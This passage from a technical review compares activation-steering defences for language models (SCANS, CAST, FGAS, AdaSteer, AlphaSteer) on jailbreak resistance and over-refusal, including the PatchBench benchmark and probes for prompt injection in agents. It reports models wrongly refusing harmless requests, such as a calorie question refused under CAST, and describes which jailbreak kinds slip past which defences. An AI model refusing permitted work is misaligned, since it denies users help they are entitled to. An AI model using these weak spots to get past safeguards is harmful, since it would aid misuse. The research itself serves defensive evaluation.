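| Qwen, 7B | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama, 3B | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma, 2B | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

Over-refusal fell on all four models. Safety changed by at most 5 points on plain requests but fell by 9 to 25 points against jailbreaks. A test with only undisguised requests, like those in the SCANS paper, would not have shown this drop. The 100% for the larger Llama is also a mixed result, because many readers consider prompts in the OR-Bench hard subset harmful.

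Protecting the reading along r was therefore not enough to protect the model. One possible reason, suggested by Chua and colleagues' findings, is that many jailbreaks already lower the refusal reading. Any refusals that remain may then depend on other signals, including the model's sensitivity to alarming words, which the method removes.

### Models that reason before they answer

Nearly all of these experiments used chat models that reply at once. Reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, which can affect whether they refuse. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They found that both the hidden states and the written reasoning support refusal. Steering had a much stronger effect when the model wrote new reasoning while being steered than when it kept its original reasoning.

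What the model writes next could therefore weaken or reinforce the push from a defence that judges the prompt only once, before the reasoning begins. Zhang and colleagues list reasoning models as a limitation of LLM-VA. Its classifiers would have to read the hidden states after the reasoning, so training them would take a lot of compute, and the reasoning can differ from one run to the next.

Refusals are also harder to count. Yang and colleagues checked 50 hand-labelled replies and found that phrase matching detected only 36% of the refusals, while a safety model detected 84%.

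## A retest of SCANS against methods that only push toward refusal

A method that only pushes toward refusal can't steer a harmful prompt away from it. In 2026, researchers compared SCANS with two such methods, the older CAST and their own FGAS. Under SCANS, the models resisted fewer jailbreaks and refused many more harmless questions than under either of the others. However, the scores suggest that the researchers may not have run SCANS the way Cao and colleagues designed it.

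### How CAST decides when to push

CAST uses a refusal vector to steer and a second vector to decide whether to steer. To build the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. They followed each instruction with 100 typical openings of a refusal and 100 of a willing answer, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They then averaged the hidden states over the added opening and took the main axis of difference (the first principal component). Both sides of a pair share the same instruction, so its topic should cancel out. SCANS does not match instructions in this way when it builds its refusal vector.

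The condition vector c comes from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and an equal number of Alpaca instructions. Here Lee and colleagues averaged over every token of the prompt. To judge a new prompt, CAST projects the hidden state h onto c and measures the cosine similarity between h and its own projection:

p = ((h · c) / (c · c)) c

score = cos(h, p) = |h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

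The second formula follows from the first because p always lies on the same side as h. The score is therefore the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so hidden states that point along c and directly away from it get the same score. (In practice, CAST also passes the projection through tanh, which changes the values.) A high score need not mean harm, so a grid search is used to find the layer, the threshold and whether the gate should open above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model derived from Llama 3, the gate uses layer 7 and opens when the score is below 0.048.

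CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. The 500 harmless test prompts were unseen Alpaca instructions from the same collection as the training examples, and they had not been chosen to sound alarming. The test therefore shows that CAST can leave everyday requests alone, but it gives little evidence about whether CAST refuses harmless requests that sound alarming.

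### How FGAS decides when to push

Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, kept the one-way gate but changed what it reads. Each layer adds an attention output a and a feed-forward output f to the hidden state it receives:

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

CAST and SCANS read h_l, which mixes contributions from all layers up to l. FGAS (feed-forward-guided activation steering) reads only f_l. Luo and colleagues rely on earlier work that treats the feed-forward part as a memory where input patterns retrieve stored knowledge. They argue that a disguised request should still retrieve knowledge related to its real subject. When they replaced f_l with the full hidden state, either averaged over the prompt or taken from its last token, both defence and usefulness got worse.

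The preparation uses 505 harmful requests from AdvBench and 505 Alpaca instructions. Luo and colleagues average f_l over each prompt's tokens, subtract the overall mean, and keep only the 96 axes along which the prompts vary most. They then average each class to get a harmful centre μ_h and a harmless centre μ_b. A new prompt goes through the same steps to give a vector z, and the gate opens if:

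cos(z, μ_h) − cos(z, μ_b) ≥ θ

The two centres contain less information than they seem to. Both classes have 505 prompts and the overall mean is zero after the subtraction, so μ_b must equal −μ_h. It follows that cos(z, μ_b) = −cos(z, μ_h), and the rule reduces to:

cos(z, μ_h) ≥ θ/2

For example, if μ_h = (2, 0) and z = (0.6, 0.8), the similarity of z is 0.6 to the harmful centre and −0.6 to the harmless one. The difference is 1.2, twice the similarity to the harmful centre. FGAS therefore measures similarity to a single direction, as SCANS does, but it finds the direction differently and compares harmful prompts with harmless ones.

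A grid search chose the layer, the number of axes and the threshold θ for each model. The thresholds were −0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, which put the boundary almost halfway between the two centres. Luo and colleagues moved the threshold between −0.01 and 0.03 on Qwen3 8B, found that the results hardly changed, and concluded that FGAS is robust to it. The difference in similarity can range from −2 to 2, so this sweep covered only 1% of the range, while the sweep that showed SCANS to be so sensitive covered 10% of its range.

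The results for steering strength are more convincing. On Qwen3 8B, scores on harmless tasks stayed nearly constant as the strength rose from 0 to 3. A strength of 0.5 was enough to stop one kind of jailbreak, while another needed at least 1. If a gate rarely activates steering on harmless prompts, developers can set the strength high enough to stop the harder attacks with little effect on other users.

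### The comparison on three newer models

Luo and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They applied five kinds of jailbreak to JailbreakBench's harmful requests, and measured compliance on XSTest's 250 safe questions. Besides SCANS and CAST, they ran Jailbreak Antidote, which steers every prompt toward refusal, and the false-refusal method of Wang, Hu and colleagues. Each cell gives the average defence success rate followed by the XSTest compliance rate, both as percentages.

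| Method | Phi-4-mini | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.4 / 90.0 | 44.0 / 97.2 | 44.0 / 95.2 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 85.0 / 72.8 | 89.6 / 95.2 | 91.2 / 86.4 |
| False-refusal method | 86.4 / 45.2 | 75.0 / 86.0 | 62.0 / 82.4 |
| CAST | 97.6 / 78.8 | 98.6 / 95.6 | 92.2 / 93.6 |
| FGAS | 97.8 / 86.0 | 97.4 / 96.4 | 98.0 / 94.0 |
| SCANS | 67.6 / 69.6 | 80.6 / 78.4 | 59.6 / 42.0 |

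Compliance has a looser meaning here than in the AdaSteer tests. GPT-4 sorted the replies into full answers, partial refusals and full refusals, and Luo and colleagues counted everything except a full refusal as compliance.

FGAS had the best compliance of the five defences on every model, and the best defence success on two of the three. With FGAS, Phi-4-mini answered 10 fewer prompts than it did undefended, Gemma 3 answered 2 fewer and Qwen3 answered 3 fewer. FGAS also lowered win rates on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions by 4 to 4.5 points. A closed gate leaves the reply unchanged, so the FGAS gate must have opened for some ordinary prompts, unless the judge model was inconsistent.

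CAST defended far better than in the AdaSteer paper, where it barely improved Qwen2.5 7B's defence success. The two groups tested different models and attacks, and may also have configured CAST differently. CAST again hurt performance in mathematics, this time on Gemma 3, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 84.7% to 24.7%. In one example, a user asks how many grams of chips would fit into the day's remaining calories, and the model under CAST refuses, saying that the question is about food that could cause harm.

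### How a wrong verdict turns the cure into the cause

In the retest, SCANS increased over-refusal instead of reducing it. Out of 250 safe questions, Phi-4-mini fully refused 51 more with SCANS than without it, Gemma 3 refused 47 more, and Qwen3 refused 133 more.

The two-number model from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose a question about stealing the show on stage sits at (1.7, 0.9). This is left of the refusal line at 2, so the unsteered model answers it. If the word "stealing" gives the question a similarity score of 0.78, just above the threshold of 0.75, SCANS adds half of v. This moves the state to (2.7, 0.9), and the model refuses the question.

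Whether such errors outweigh the benefits depends on how much the model over-refused before steering. If the push is strong enough to decide every reply, the steered model refuses exactly the harmless prompts that the probe judges harmful. Steering then reduces over-refusal only if the probe's error rate on harmless prompts is lower than the model's original refusal rate. On XSTest, the probe wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe questions for Llama 2 7B, which had refused 58% of them, so the model improved a great deal. Qwen3 8B refused only 4.8% without steering, so a probe with the same error rate would more than double its refusals.

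A one-way gate with the same probe would push the same misjudged questions toward refusal, so the push away from refusal does not explain the extra refusals. SCANS's probe or threshold must have flagged many more of XSTest's safe questions than the FGAS gate did. A push in either direction can also garble a reply, and GPT-4 may have counted some garbled replies as refusals. For example, Phi-4-mini under SCANS answered the question about stealing the show with a stray instruction to complete "the thought above" more positively.

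### Did the retest run SCANS as designed?

The developers of FGAS, a rival method, ran the retest and had no incentive to find good settings for SCANS. Their appendix lists the layers, thresholds and strengths they chose for FGAS on each model, but gives no settings for SCANS or the other rivals. This omission is serious because SCANS depends heavily on its threshold, and borrowed settings may already have hurt it in the LLM-VA comparison.

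The scores for general ability are odder. SCANS steers every prompt, and in Cao and colleagues' own tests it changed the MMLU score of all four models. In the retest, the scores with SCANS were identical to the unsteered ones, to the decimal, on both MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) and GSM8K:

| Test | Phi-4-mini | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, no defence → SCANS | 66.5 → 66.5 | 59.1 → 59.1 | 74.4 → 74.4 |
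| GSM8K, no defence → SCANS | 89.3 → 89.3 | 84.7 → 84.7 | 91.3 → 91.3 |

One such match could be a coincidence, since steering might fix as many answers as it spoils. Six matches are hard to explain that way, especially because GSM8K problems require several steps of written reasoning that steering could disrupt.

The jailbreak results have the same pattern. SCANS did not change the defence success rate at all in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and attack.

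| Attack | Phi-4-mini | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised and reassembled text | 73 → 73 | 39 → 99 | 53 → 96 |
| Formal logic | 69 → 69 | 20 → 89 | 25 → 25 |
| Persuasion | 75 → 81 | 55 → 78 | 52 → 85 |
| Nested in another task | 57 → 57 | 36 → 67 | 39 → 41 |
| Encryption and code | 58 → 58 | 70 → 70 | 51 → 51 |

If SCANS had classified these attacks as harmful, its push toward refusal should have raised the defence success rate, as it did elsewhere. Classifying them as harmless should have pushed the model away from refusal and lowered the rate. Phi-4-mini withstood 73% of the disguised-text attacks without a defence, so its rate could have fallen substantially. But defence success did not fall in any of the 15 combinations.

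A likely explanation is that Luo and colleagues ran SCANS so that it either pushed toward refusal or did nothing. Their paper groups it with CAST as a method that steers only when a signal passes a threshold, and their general formula allows a push of either 0 or +1. They also had the models always pick the most probable next token, so a push of 0 would reproduce the unsteered reply word for word and leave every score unchanged. In the printed example of a question about how to "slay" a dance performance, the visible part of Qwen3's reply under SCANS is identical to its unsteered reply.

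Other explanations fit less well. A very weak push could have left the maths scores unchanged, but it would not have made Qwen3 refuse 133 more harmless questions. If Luo and colleagues had accidentally switched SCANS off for the two ability tests, that would not explain the jailbreak results. Only their code could show which explanation is right.

The results for the false-refusal method raise a similar doubt. Goyal and Daumé found that it reduced over-refusal and weakened the models against jailbreaks. In the retest, it increased over-refusal and strengthened the models on all three. Luo and colleagues describe the method as steering every query with an adjusted safety vector, so they may have added a refusal vector instead of erasing a false-refusal vector, as Goyal and Daumé did.

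If SCANS did steer only toward refusal in the retest, the results are evidence about its probe, not about bidirectional steering. The probe still seems to have done poorly on Qwen3 8B, flagging more than half of XSTest's safe questions and missing every logic-based attack. With the original sign rule, SCANS would have pushed the model away from refusing the attacks the probe missed, so the defence success rates could have been even lower. The rule could also have removed at most 12 refusals on XSTest's safe questions, because Qwen3 refused only 12 of them without steering.

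### Harmless training examples and false alarms

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. CAST and FGAS both build their probes by comparing harmful requests with Alpaca instructions, which also differ from those requests in vocabulary, subject and style. The SCANS probe is built from harmful examples alone, so there is no basis for separating the features that make them harmful from the other features they share.

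Wang, Wei and colleagues concluded from controlled experiments in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious prompts fail on unfamiliar data because they learn superficial patterns. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives an example. It measures each probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random prompt from one group above a random prompt from another, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe on an early layer largely detected topic, with an AUROC of 0.866 for telling two harmless collections apart but only 0.643 for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in the same benchmark. A probe on a middle layer reached 0.933 on harm, but it could also separate the harmless collections, at 0.792.

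More varied harmless examples might reduce these errors. In June 2026, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that adding 150 varied harmless prompts to a probe's training data cut its false alarms on unfamiliar prompts from 80–100% to 0–1%. But in November, Mitra added a notice saying that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's empirical results unsupported.

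Better evidence comes from research on detecting prompt injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied AI agents that read emails, files and web pages for a user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material. A probe reads the agent's hidden state just before the agent acts and flags suspected injections. In the usual training data, the harmless examples come from other moments in attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in position and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only position and text lengths, and no hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test.

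Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two kinds of matched harmless examples. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" is a harmless notice in the attacker's formatting. They tested each addition separately, using the same classifier. The table gives the median percentage of harmless cases flagged across six models. The last column covers a kind of harmless text that never appeared in training, instructions to human readers such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

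| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| + other moments from clean conversations | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| + clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| + look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| + clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Extra harmless data helped little unless it matched the attacks. Clean twins barely reduced false alarms on look-alikes because they lacked the attacker's formatting. The improvement partly carried over to harmless instructions, a kind of text the probe had not seen in training.

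In applications absent from the training data, the probe trained with all the additions, including some plainly worded attacks, still raised few false alarms. But at the default threshold, it flagged only 58% of plainly worded attacks there, compared with 89% for the same classifier on standard data. The additions had lowered its scores in general, so a developer would need to reset the threshold for each new application.

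These experiments did not involve jailbreaks or steering, so their figures cannot be applied to SCANS or CAST, though the reasoning does seem to apply. XSTest matches safe questions with unsafe counterparts in much the way that Kale and Vishwanath recommend, and a probe trained on such pairs could not rely on the word "kill". AdaSteer already partly does this by taking harmless examples from OR-Bench, whose labels are disputed. But look-alikes may not be necessary, since FGAS used only plain Alpaca instructions and still led to few extra refusals on XSTest.

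Alarming words are only one source of false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* describes a probe that flagged a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science because the question was wrapped in a fake system upgrade that resembled a jailbreak. This happened when the probe's threshold was set using only harmless prompts with alarming content, but not when it was set on a broader mix of prompts.

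The same study shows that where a probe reads can matter as much as its training examples. A user asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered, but a harm detector reading the end of the user's text flagged the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused, and the detector wrongly flagged the request only at the end of the chat template, where it reproduced the model's mistaken refusal.

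Another option is to avoid learning from harmful examples. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) record which harmless reference prompts lie closest to a new prompt at each layer, and flag the prompt if the sequence looks unusual. On Llama 2 7B, their detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and only 2% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from OR-Bench. It only detects attacks, but its output could be used to decide when to steer.

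### What a one-way gate gives up

A method that only pushes toward refusal cannot raise compliance above the unsteered model's level, even if its gate never misfires. In the retest, that level was 90.0% for Phi-4-mini, 97.2% for Gemma 3 and 95.2% for Qwen3, and CAST and FGAS both had lower compliance on every model.

On these models and this test, a method loses little by being unable to push toward answering. The unsteered models fully refused 25, 7 and 12 of the 250 safe questions, so even a perfect bidirectional method could have corrected at most that many full refusals. On Llama 2 7B, by contrast, Cao and colleagues had cut refusals by 122, which a gate that only pushes toward refusal could not have done.

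XSTest may understate how much newer models would gain from being pushed toward answering. In the LLM-VA tests, unsteered Qwen3 14B refused about two fifths of the OR-Bench prompts, and a gate that only pushes toward refusal would leave all of those refusals in place, justified or not.

Developers could give a gate a second rule that subtracts the refusal vector for chosen kinds of prompt. Lee and colleagues tried this with CAST, removing refusals in some categories while adding them in others. They found that the two kinds of rule could conflict and that the added refusals often became less reliable.

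## PatchBench: how AdaSteer treats harmless prompts that resemble attacks

XSTest and OKTest use the same questions for every model. PatchBench, which Canesse and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from harmful requests that a particular model answered. It then tests whether a defence stops those answers without making the model refuse harmless prompts that look similar. AdaSteer, which steers models both toward and away from refusal, did much worse on this test than on the tests its developers used.

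### From real failures to neighbourhoods

Canesse and colleagues collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets. They removed duplicates, malformed items and prompts with only weak harmful intent, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. WildGuard, a classifier that labels unsafe replies and refusals, found 6,380 cases in which a model answered unsafely. A judge model ranked these cases by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers read the top 200 for each model. They kept the 50 clearest failures per model, 400 in all. Some of these prompts are undisguised, and both examples printed in the paper are direct questions.

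A second language model, Mistral Large, then wrote 29 neighbours for each failure:

- 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, a French and a Spanish translation, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling.
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure, which keep the form of the request, including any multiple-choice options, but replace its aim.
- 5 harmless prompts that reuse the main harmful words.

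As an invented and very mild example, suppose a model had explained how to sneak into a cinema without paying. A harmful variant might be "What's the best way to see a film without a ticket?" A harmless prompt with the same structure might be "How do I get into a cinema without queuing?", and one with the same words might be "Why did teenagers in the 1950s sneak into cinemas?"

Each neighbourhood contributes to two scores. The harmful-neighbour correction score is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its variants) that the model refuses. The benign-neighbour preservation score is the percentage of the 10 harmless prompts that it does not refuse. If a steered model refused 18 of the harmful cinema prompts and 3 of the harmless ones, it would score 90 for correction and 70 for preservation. Across 50 failures, each model receives about 1,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless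 ones.

### AdaSteer's scores

Canesse and colleagues rebuilt AdaSteer and tested it on four small models. In an appendix, they also tested Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. The table gives the two scores without steering and with AdaSteer, followed by the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Correction | Preservation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 → 87.9 | 98.6 → 84.4 | −2.50 |
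| Mistral 7B | 32.2 → 77.2 | 99.2 → 96.0 | −11.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 → 88.5 | 97.1 → 65.3 | −5.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 87.6 | 98.8 → 86.7 | −4.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 → 73.6 | 98.6 → 84.2 | not reported |

AdaSteer raised correction by at least 45 points on every model. It worked on Scout, which is far larger than the largest model Zhao and colleagues tested, at 14 billion parameters. The gains are large partly because the benchmark consists of each model's own failures and close variants of them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* that AdaSteer raised Llama 3.1 8B's defence success only from 72.43% to 79.36% on BeaverTails, a general collection of harmful requests.

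These failures depend on wording. The model had answered every original prompt, yet the unsteered models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts in the neighbourhoods.

Preservation fell on all five models. Mistral 7B lost 3.2 points, or about 16 harmless prompts out of 500, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 31.8 points, or about 160. Readers could not have inferred this difference from MMLU, where Mistral lost the most.

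The MMLU score can fall while preservation stays the same, because preservation counts only refusals and a push can spoil an answer without turning it into a refusal. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case on Qwen2.5 7B. AdaSteer reduced the model's accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K from 82.9% to 7.4%, but reduced its XSTest compliance only from 96.8% to 90.4%. Llama 3.1 8B lost less than three points on the same problems. Zhao and colleagues had measured general usefulness only with AlpacaEval, where a collapse in mathematics could easily go unnoticed.

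### A gain and a loss on the same model

Zhao and colleagues reported that AdaSteer raised Llama 3.1 8B's average compliance on XSTest and OKTest from 94.40% to 97.85%, but in PatchBench the same model's preservation fell from 97.1 to 65.3. Qwen2.5 3B also appears in both papers. Its compliance fell by 0.7 points in the original tests, and its preservation fell by 14.2 points in PatchBench.

An outside test by Kwon and colleagues agrees with the original result for Llama. They measured XSTest compliance of 93.6% without steering and 94.4% with AdaSteer, a gain of two prompts out of 250. AdaSteer therefore does not always make Llama 3.1 8B refuse more harmless prompts. The loss on PatchBench must come from its prompts, the way Canesse and colleagues rebuilt and scored the method, or a combination of these.

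The unsteered Llama refused just 2.9% of PatchBench's harmless neighbours, so AdaSteer could have raised the score by at most 2.9 points. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it could have gained 5.6 points and gained 3.45. The limited room for improvement explains why PatchBench shows no gain, but not why the score fell by 31.8 points.

The change of judge probably hides part of the loss. Zhao and colleagues counted only full answers as compliance, but Canesse and colleagues use a more lenient standard and count any reply that WildGuard does not class as a refusal. When three people labelled 202 of the PatchBench replies, WildGuard agreed with their majority verdict on 92.6% of them, but it missed 11 of the 78 refusals and wrongly flagged 4 of the 124 other replies. A judge that misses a fixed share of refusals overstates compliance most for the methods that cause the most refusals, contrary to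 Canesse and colleagues' argument that the bias affects all methods equally.

A more plausible cause is that the harmless prompts closely resemble real attacks. AdaSteer calculates its pushes from a prompt's position along two directions. A harmless prompt that shares its form or vocabulary with a harmful one may have a similar position, and would then get a similar push. The harmful prompts in PatchBench need a strong push, because the model would otherwise answer many of them. The same problem appeared earlier on Qwen2.5 7B, where OKTest questions overlapped with foreign-language jailbreaks.

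The loss also occurred when Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o, instead of Mistral Large, write the neighbourhoods. In that test, AdaSteer lowered Llama's preservation from 98.2 to 70.4.

### Differences in the rebuilt version

Canesse and colleagues also used different examples to rebuild AdaSteer. Zhao and colleagues had built Llama's directions from only 15 prompts of each kind, taking the harmless ones from OR-Bench. Canesse and colleagues used 300 answered and 1,200 refused harmful prompts from their own benchmark's training set. Their harmless prompts came from Alpaca and COCONOT, a dataset about when models should decline requests.

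The harmful training prompts therefore closely matched the harmful test prompts, but the harmless training prompts did not closely match the harmless neighbours. This could make the push toward answering too weak for prompts that resemble attacks. The tuning partly guarded against this, because the validation set included harmless neighbours of both kinds, and Canesse and colleagues chose settings by averaging the success rates on harmful and harmless prompts.

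The fitted coefficients raise a more specific doubt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rebuilt line for the refusal push is:

λ_r = −0.0006279 · pos_RD + 106.3

On this line, λ_r reaches zero only when pos_RD is about 169,000. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of the same model, the average readings ranged from about −75 to −26, and λ_r changes by only 0.03 over that range. Readings depend on the layer and on the length of the direction vector, so they may be larger in the rebuilt version. But unless they are thousands of times larger, the line gives every prompt a value near 106, which is presumably far above any usable limit. Every prompt would then get the same maximum push toward refusal, and the method would lose half of what makes it adaptive. The paper lists the coefficients but not the limits, so readers can't confirm from it whether this happens.

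The push toward answering may also come too late, because the rebuilt version applies it only in the last quarter of the layers. In the SCANS tests, steering late layers corrected fewer wrongful refusals than steering middle layers.

The size of the loss is consistent with a weak push toward answering. When Zhao and colleagues removed that push from their own version, Llama's compliance fell to 82.3% on one of their two over-refusal tests and to 66.4% on the other. The second figure is close to the 65.3 in PatchBench, but the prompts differ, so the match is only suggestive. Running the rebuilt version on XSTest would help separate the effect of the prompts from that of the rebuild, but Canesse and colleagues tested it only on their neighbourhoods and MMLU.

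### AlphaSteer: a map that should leave harmless prompts alone

Canesse and colleagues also tested AlphaSteer, which replaces the fixed steering vector with one calculated from each prompt's hidden state:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here Δ is a matrix learned separately for each steered layer, and λ is the steering strength. *AlphaSteer* aims to make Δh close to zero for harmless prompts, so that steering changes almost nothing, and close to a refusal vector r for harmful prompts. The method has no push toward answering.

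To meet the first goal, the developers record the hidden states of many harmless prompts and find the directions in which those states have almost no component. A projection matrix P keeps only these directions. The learned matrix is Δ = MP, so P removes what is typical of the harmless training prompts before M acts. The developers then choose M by regularised least squares so that MPh is close to r for a set of harmful prompts.

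A two-number example shows what this protects. Suppose that all the harmless training prompts have a second number of 0, and the harmful ones have a second number of 1. P then erases the first number. If r = (2, 0), a suitable map is:

Δ(h₁, h₂) = (2h₂, 0)

With λ = 1, an ordinary harmless prompt at (1, 0) gets no push. A jailbreak at (1.6, 1) gets the full push of (2, 0), which moves it to (3.6, 1), past the refusal line at 2. A harmless prompt with the same layout as the harmful training prompts might sit at (1.5, 0.6). A push of (1.2, 0) would move it to (2.7, 0.6), so the model would refuse it. The method protects only harmless prompts that resemble its harmless training examples. It also has no threshold, so a prompt that partly resembles an attack gets part of the push.

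### Comparing the four methods

The other two methods compared are CAST, which has a one-way gate, and constant steering, which adds the same refusal vector to every prompt. Each cell gives correction first, then preservation.

| Model | No steering | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer | CAST | Constant steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 |
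| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 89.9 / 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.4 / 47.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 |

AdaSteer corrected more failures and preserved more harmless answers than CAST on Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. On the two Llama models it corrected more failures but preserved fewer harmless answers. AlphaSteer cannot push toward answering, yet it preserved more harmless answers than AdaSteer on Qwen, Llama 3.1 and Gemma, though on Gemma it also corrected far fewer failures. In this test, pushing in both directions did not make a method the best at protecting harmless prompts, but the doubts about the rebuilt AdaSteer apply here too.

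CAST and constant steering use the same refusal vector at the same strength, so comparing them shows the effect of CAST's gate. On Gemma 3 4B, the gate raised preservation by 48.4 points and lowered correction by 28.6. On Scout, it lowered correction by 17.9 points and left preservation almost unchanged, because constant steering already caused few refusals of harmless prompts. The strength chosen for Scout may have been too low. Each method is reported at only one strength per model, and different strengths could change how the methods rank.

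Small gaps in the table mean little because the paper gives no error bars and the prompts within a neighbourhood are closely related, so 500 harmless prompts provide less evidence than 500 independent ones would. With GPT-4o's neighbourhoods, Llama 3.1's preservation was 60.6 under CAST and 70.4 under AdaSteer, which reverses their order. Scores for different models are not directly comparable, since each model is tested on prompts based on its own failures. More than half of Llama 3.1's failures concern computer crime, while more than half of Qwen2.5 3B's concern other crimes, fraud and abuse.

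All four methods lost at least 23 points of preservation on Llama 3.1 8B, so AdaSteer's design cannot be the only cause of its loss there. Because the methods share much of their training data, the table cannot show whether the model, its neighbourhoods or the training data made harmless prompts so hard to protect.

AlphaSteer's PatchBench result also differs from its developers' own. They reported that Llama 3.1 8B's XSTest compliance fell only from 92.4% to 91.2%, compared with a fall from 97.1% to 73.8% in PatchBench. Two other groups also found weaknesses. In the LLM-VA tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same model with AlphaSteer refused 61.87% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and 27.07% of safe XSTest questions. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* reports that AlphaSteer had a worse trade-off with MMLU accuracy than the paper's own method on three models, most clearly on Qwen2.5 7B.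 Both groups were promoting rival methods. Canesse and colleagues were not, but finding side effects makes a benchmark designed to measure them look more useful.

AlphaSteer is designed to leave harmless prompts unchanged, but its MMLU accuracy surprisingly fell by about 10 points on both Mistral and Gemma. The exam's questions may lie partly outside the directions that the harmless training prompts cover. CAST lost at most 3.44 points on any model, probably because its gate usually stayed closed. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST's MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.07 points, but its preservation fell by 26.3 points. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a general exam can miss damage to how a model handles harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

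### Overblocking by words and by structure

The two kinds of harmless neighbour show what the defences react to. If a model refuses the question about 1950s teenagers, the defence is probably reacting to the words "sneak" and "cinema". If it refuses the question about avoiding the queue, the defence is more likely reacting to the form of the request.

On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer caused few extra refusals of harmless prompts that share words with attacks, but many of harmless prompts that share their structure. The two families of prompts are the same size and the losses on them average 23.3 points, so if the loss from shared words were zero, the loss from shared structure would be almost 47 points. AdaSteer's results were more mixed, with a substantial loss from shared words on Llama 3.1 and milder losses on Mistral and Gemma. CAST lost more from shared structure on Llama 3.1 and more from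 shared words on Gemma, so the kind of error depends on the model as well as the method. Constant steering caused large losses of both kinds on several models.

This breakdown helps explain why AlphaSteer did well on XSTest but badly on PatchBench with Llama 3.1. XSTest mostly tests whether a model overreacts to alarming words, so a defence that reacts mainly to structure could do well there and still do badly on PatchBench. This does not explain AdaSteer's results, because its loss from shared words on Llama 3.1 should also have appeared on XSTest. The better explanations for AdaSteer are still the prompts' closeness to real attacks and the changes in the rebuilt version.

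Training data may explain why structure matters so much. Some of the original harmful prompts are multiple-choice questions. Their harmless neighbours with the same structure still have answer options, while those with the same words don't. The harmful training prompts came from the same benchmark as the original prompts, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca and COCONOT, so a method could learn to treat an unusual layout as a sign of harm.

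Developers could add harmless prompts with the same structure to the training data, much as Kale and Vishwanath added harmless look-alikes to reduce false alarms about prompt injections. For AlphaSteer, however, adding these prompts to the harmless set would make P erase the directions they occupy. If harmful prompts differ from ordinary ones mainly along those directions, the map would be less able to detect them.

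## What happens when a harmful prompt is pushed away from refusal

PatchBench shows how defences treat harmless prompts that resemble attacks, but a bidirectional method can also wrongly push a harmful prompt toward an answer. In AdaSteer's ablation, the push toward answering, used alone, cut Qwen2.5 7B's refusals of role-play attacks from 92% to 25%. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar push on other models, with and without attacks.

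### A compliance vector built from harmless prompts

Xiong and colleagues imagine a developer who adds a steering vector so that a model stops refusing ordinary requests, then releases the model. Attackers can send prompts and read the replies, but they cannot see or change the steering.

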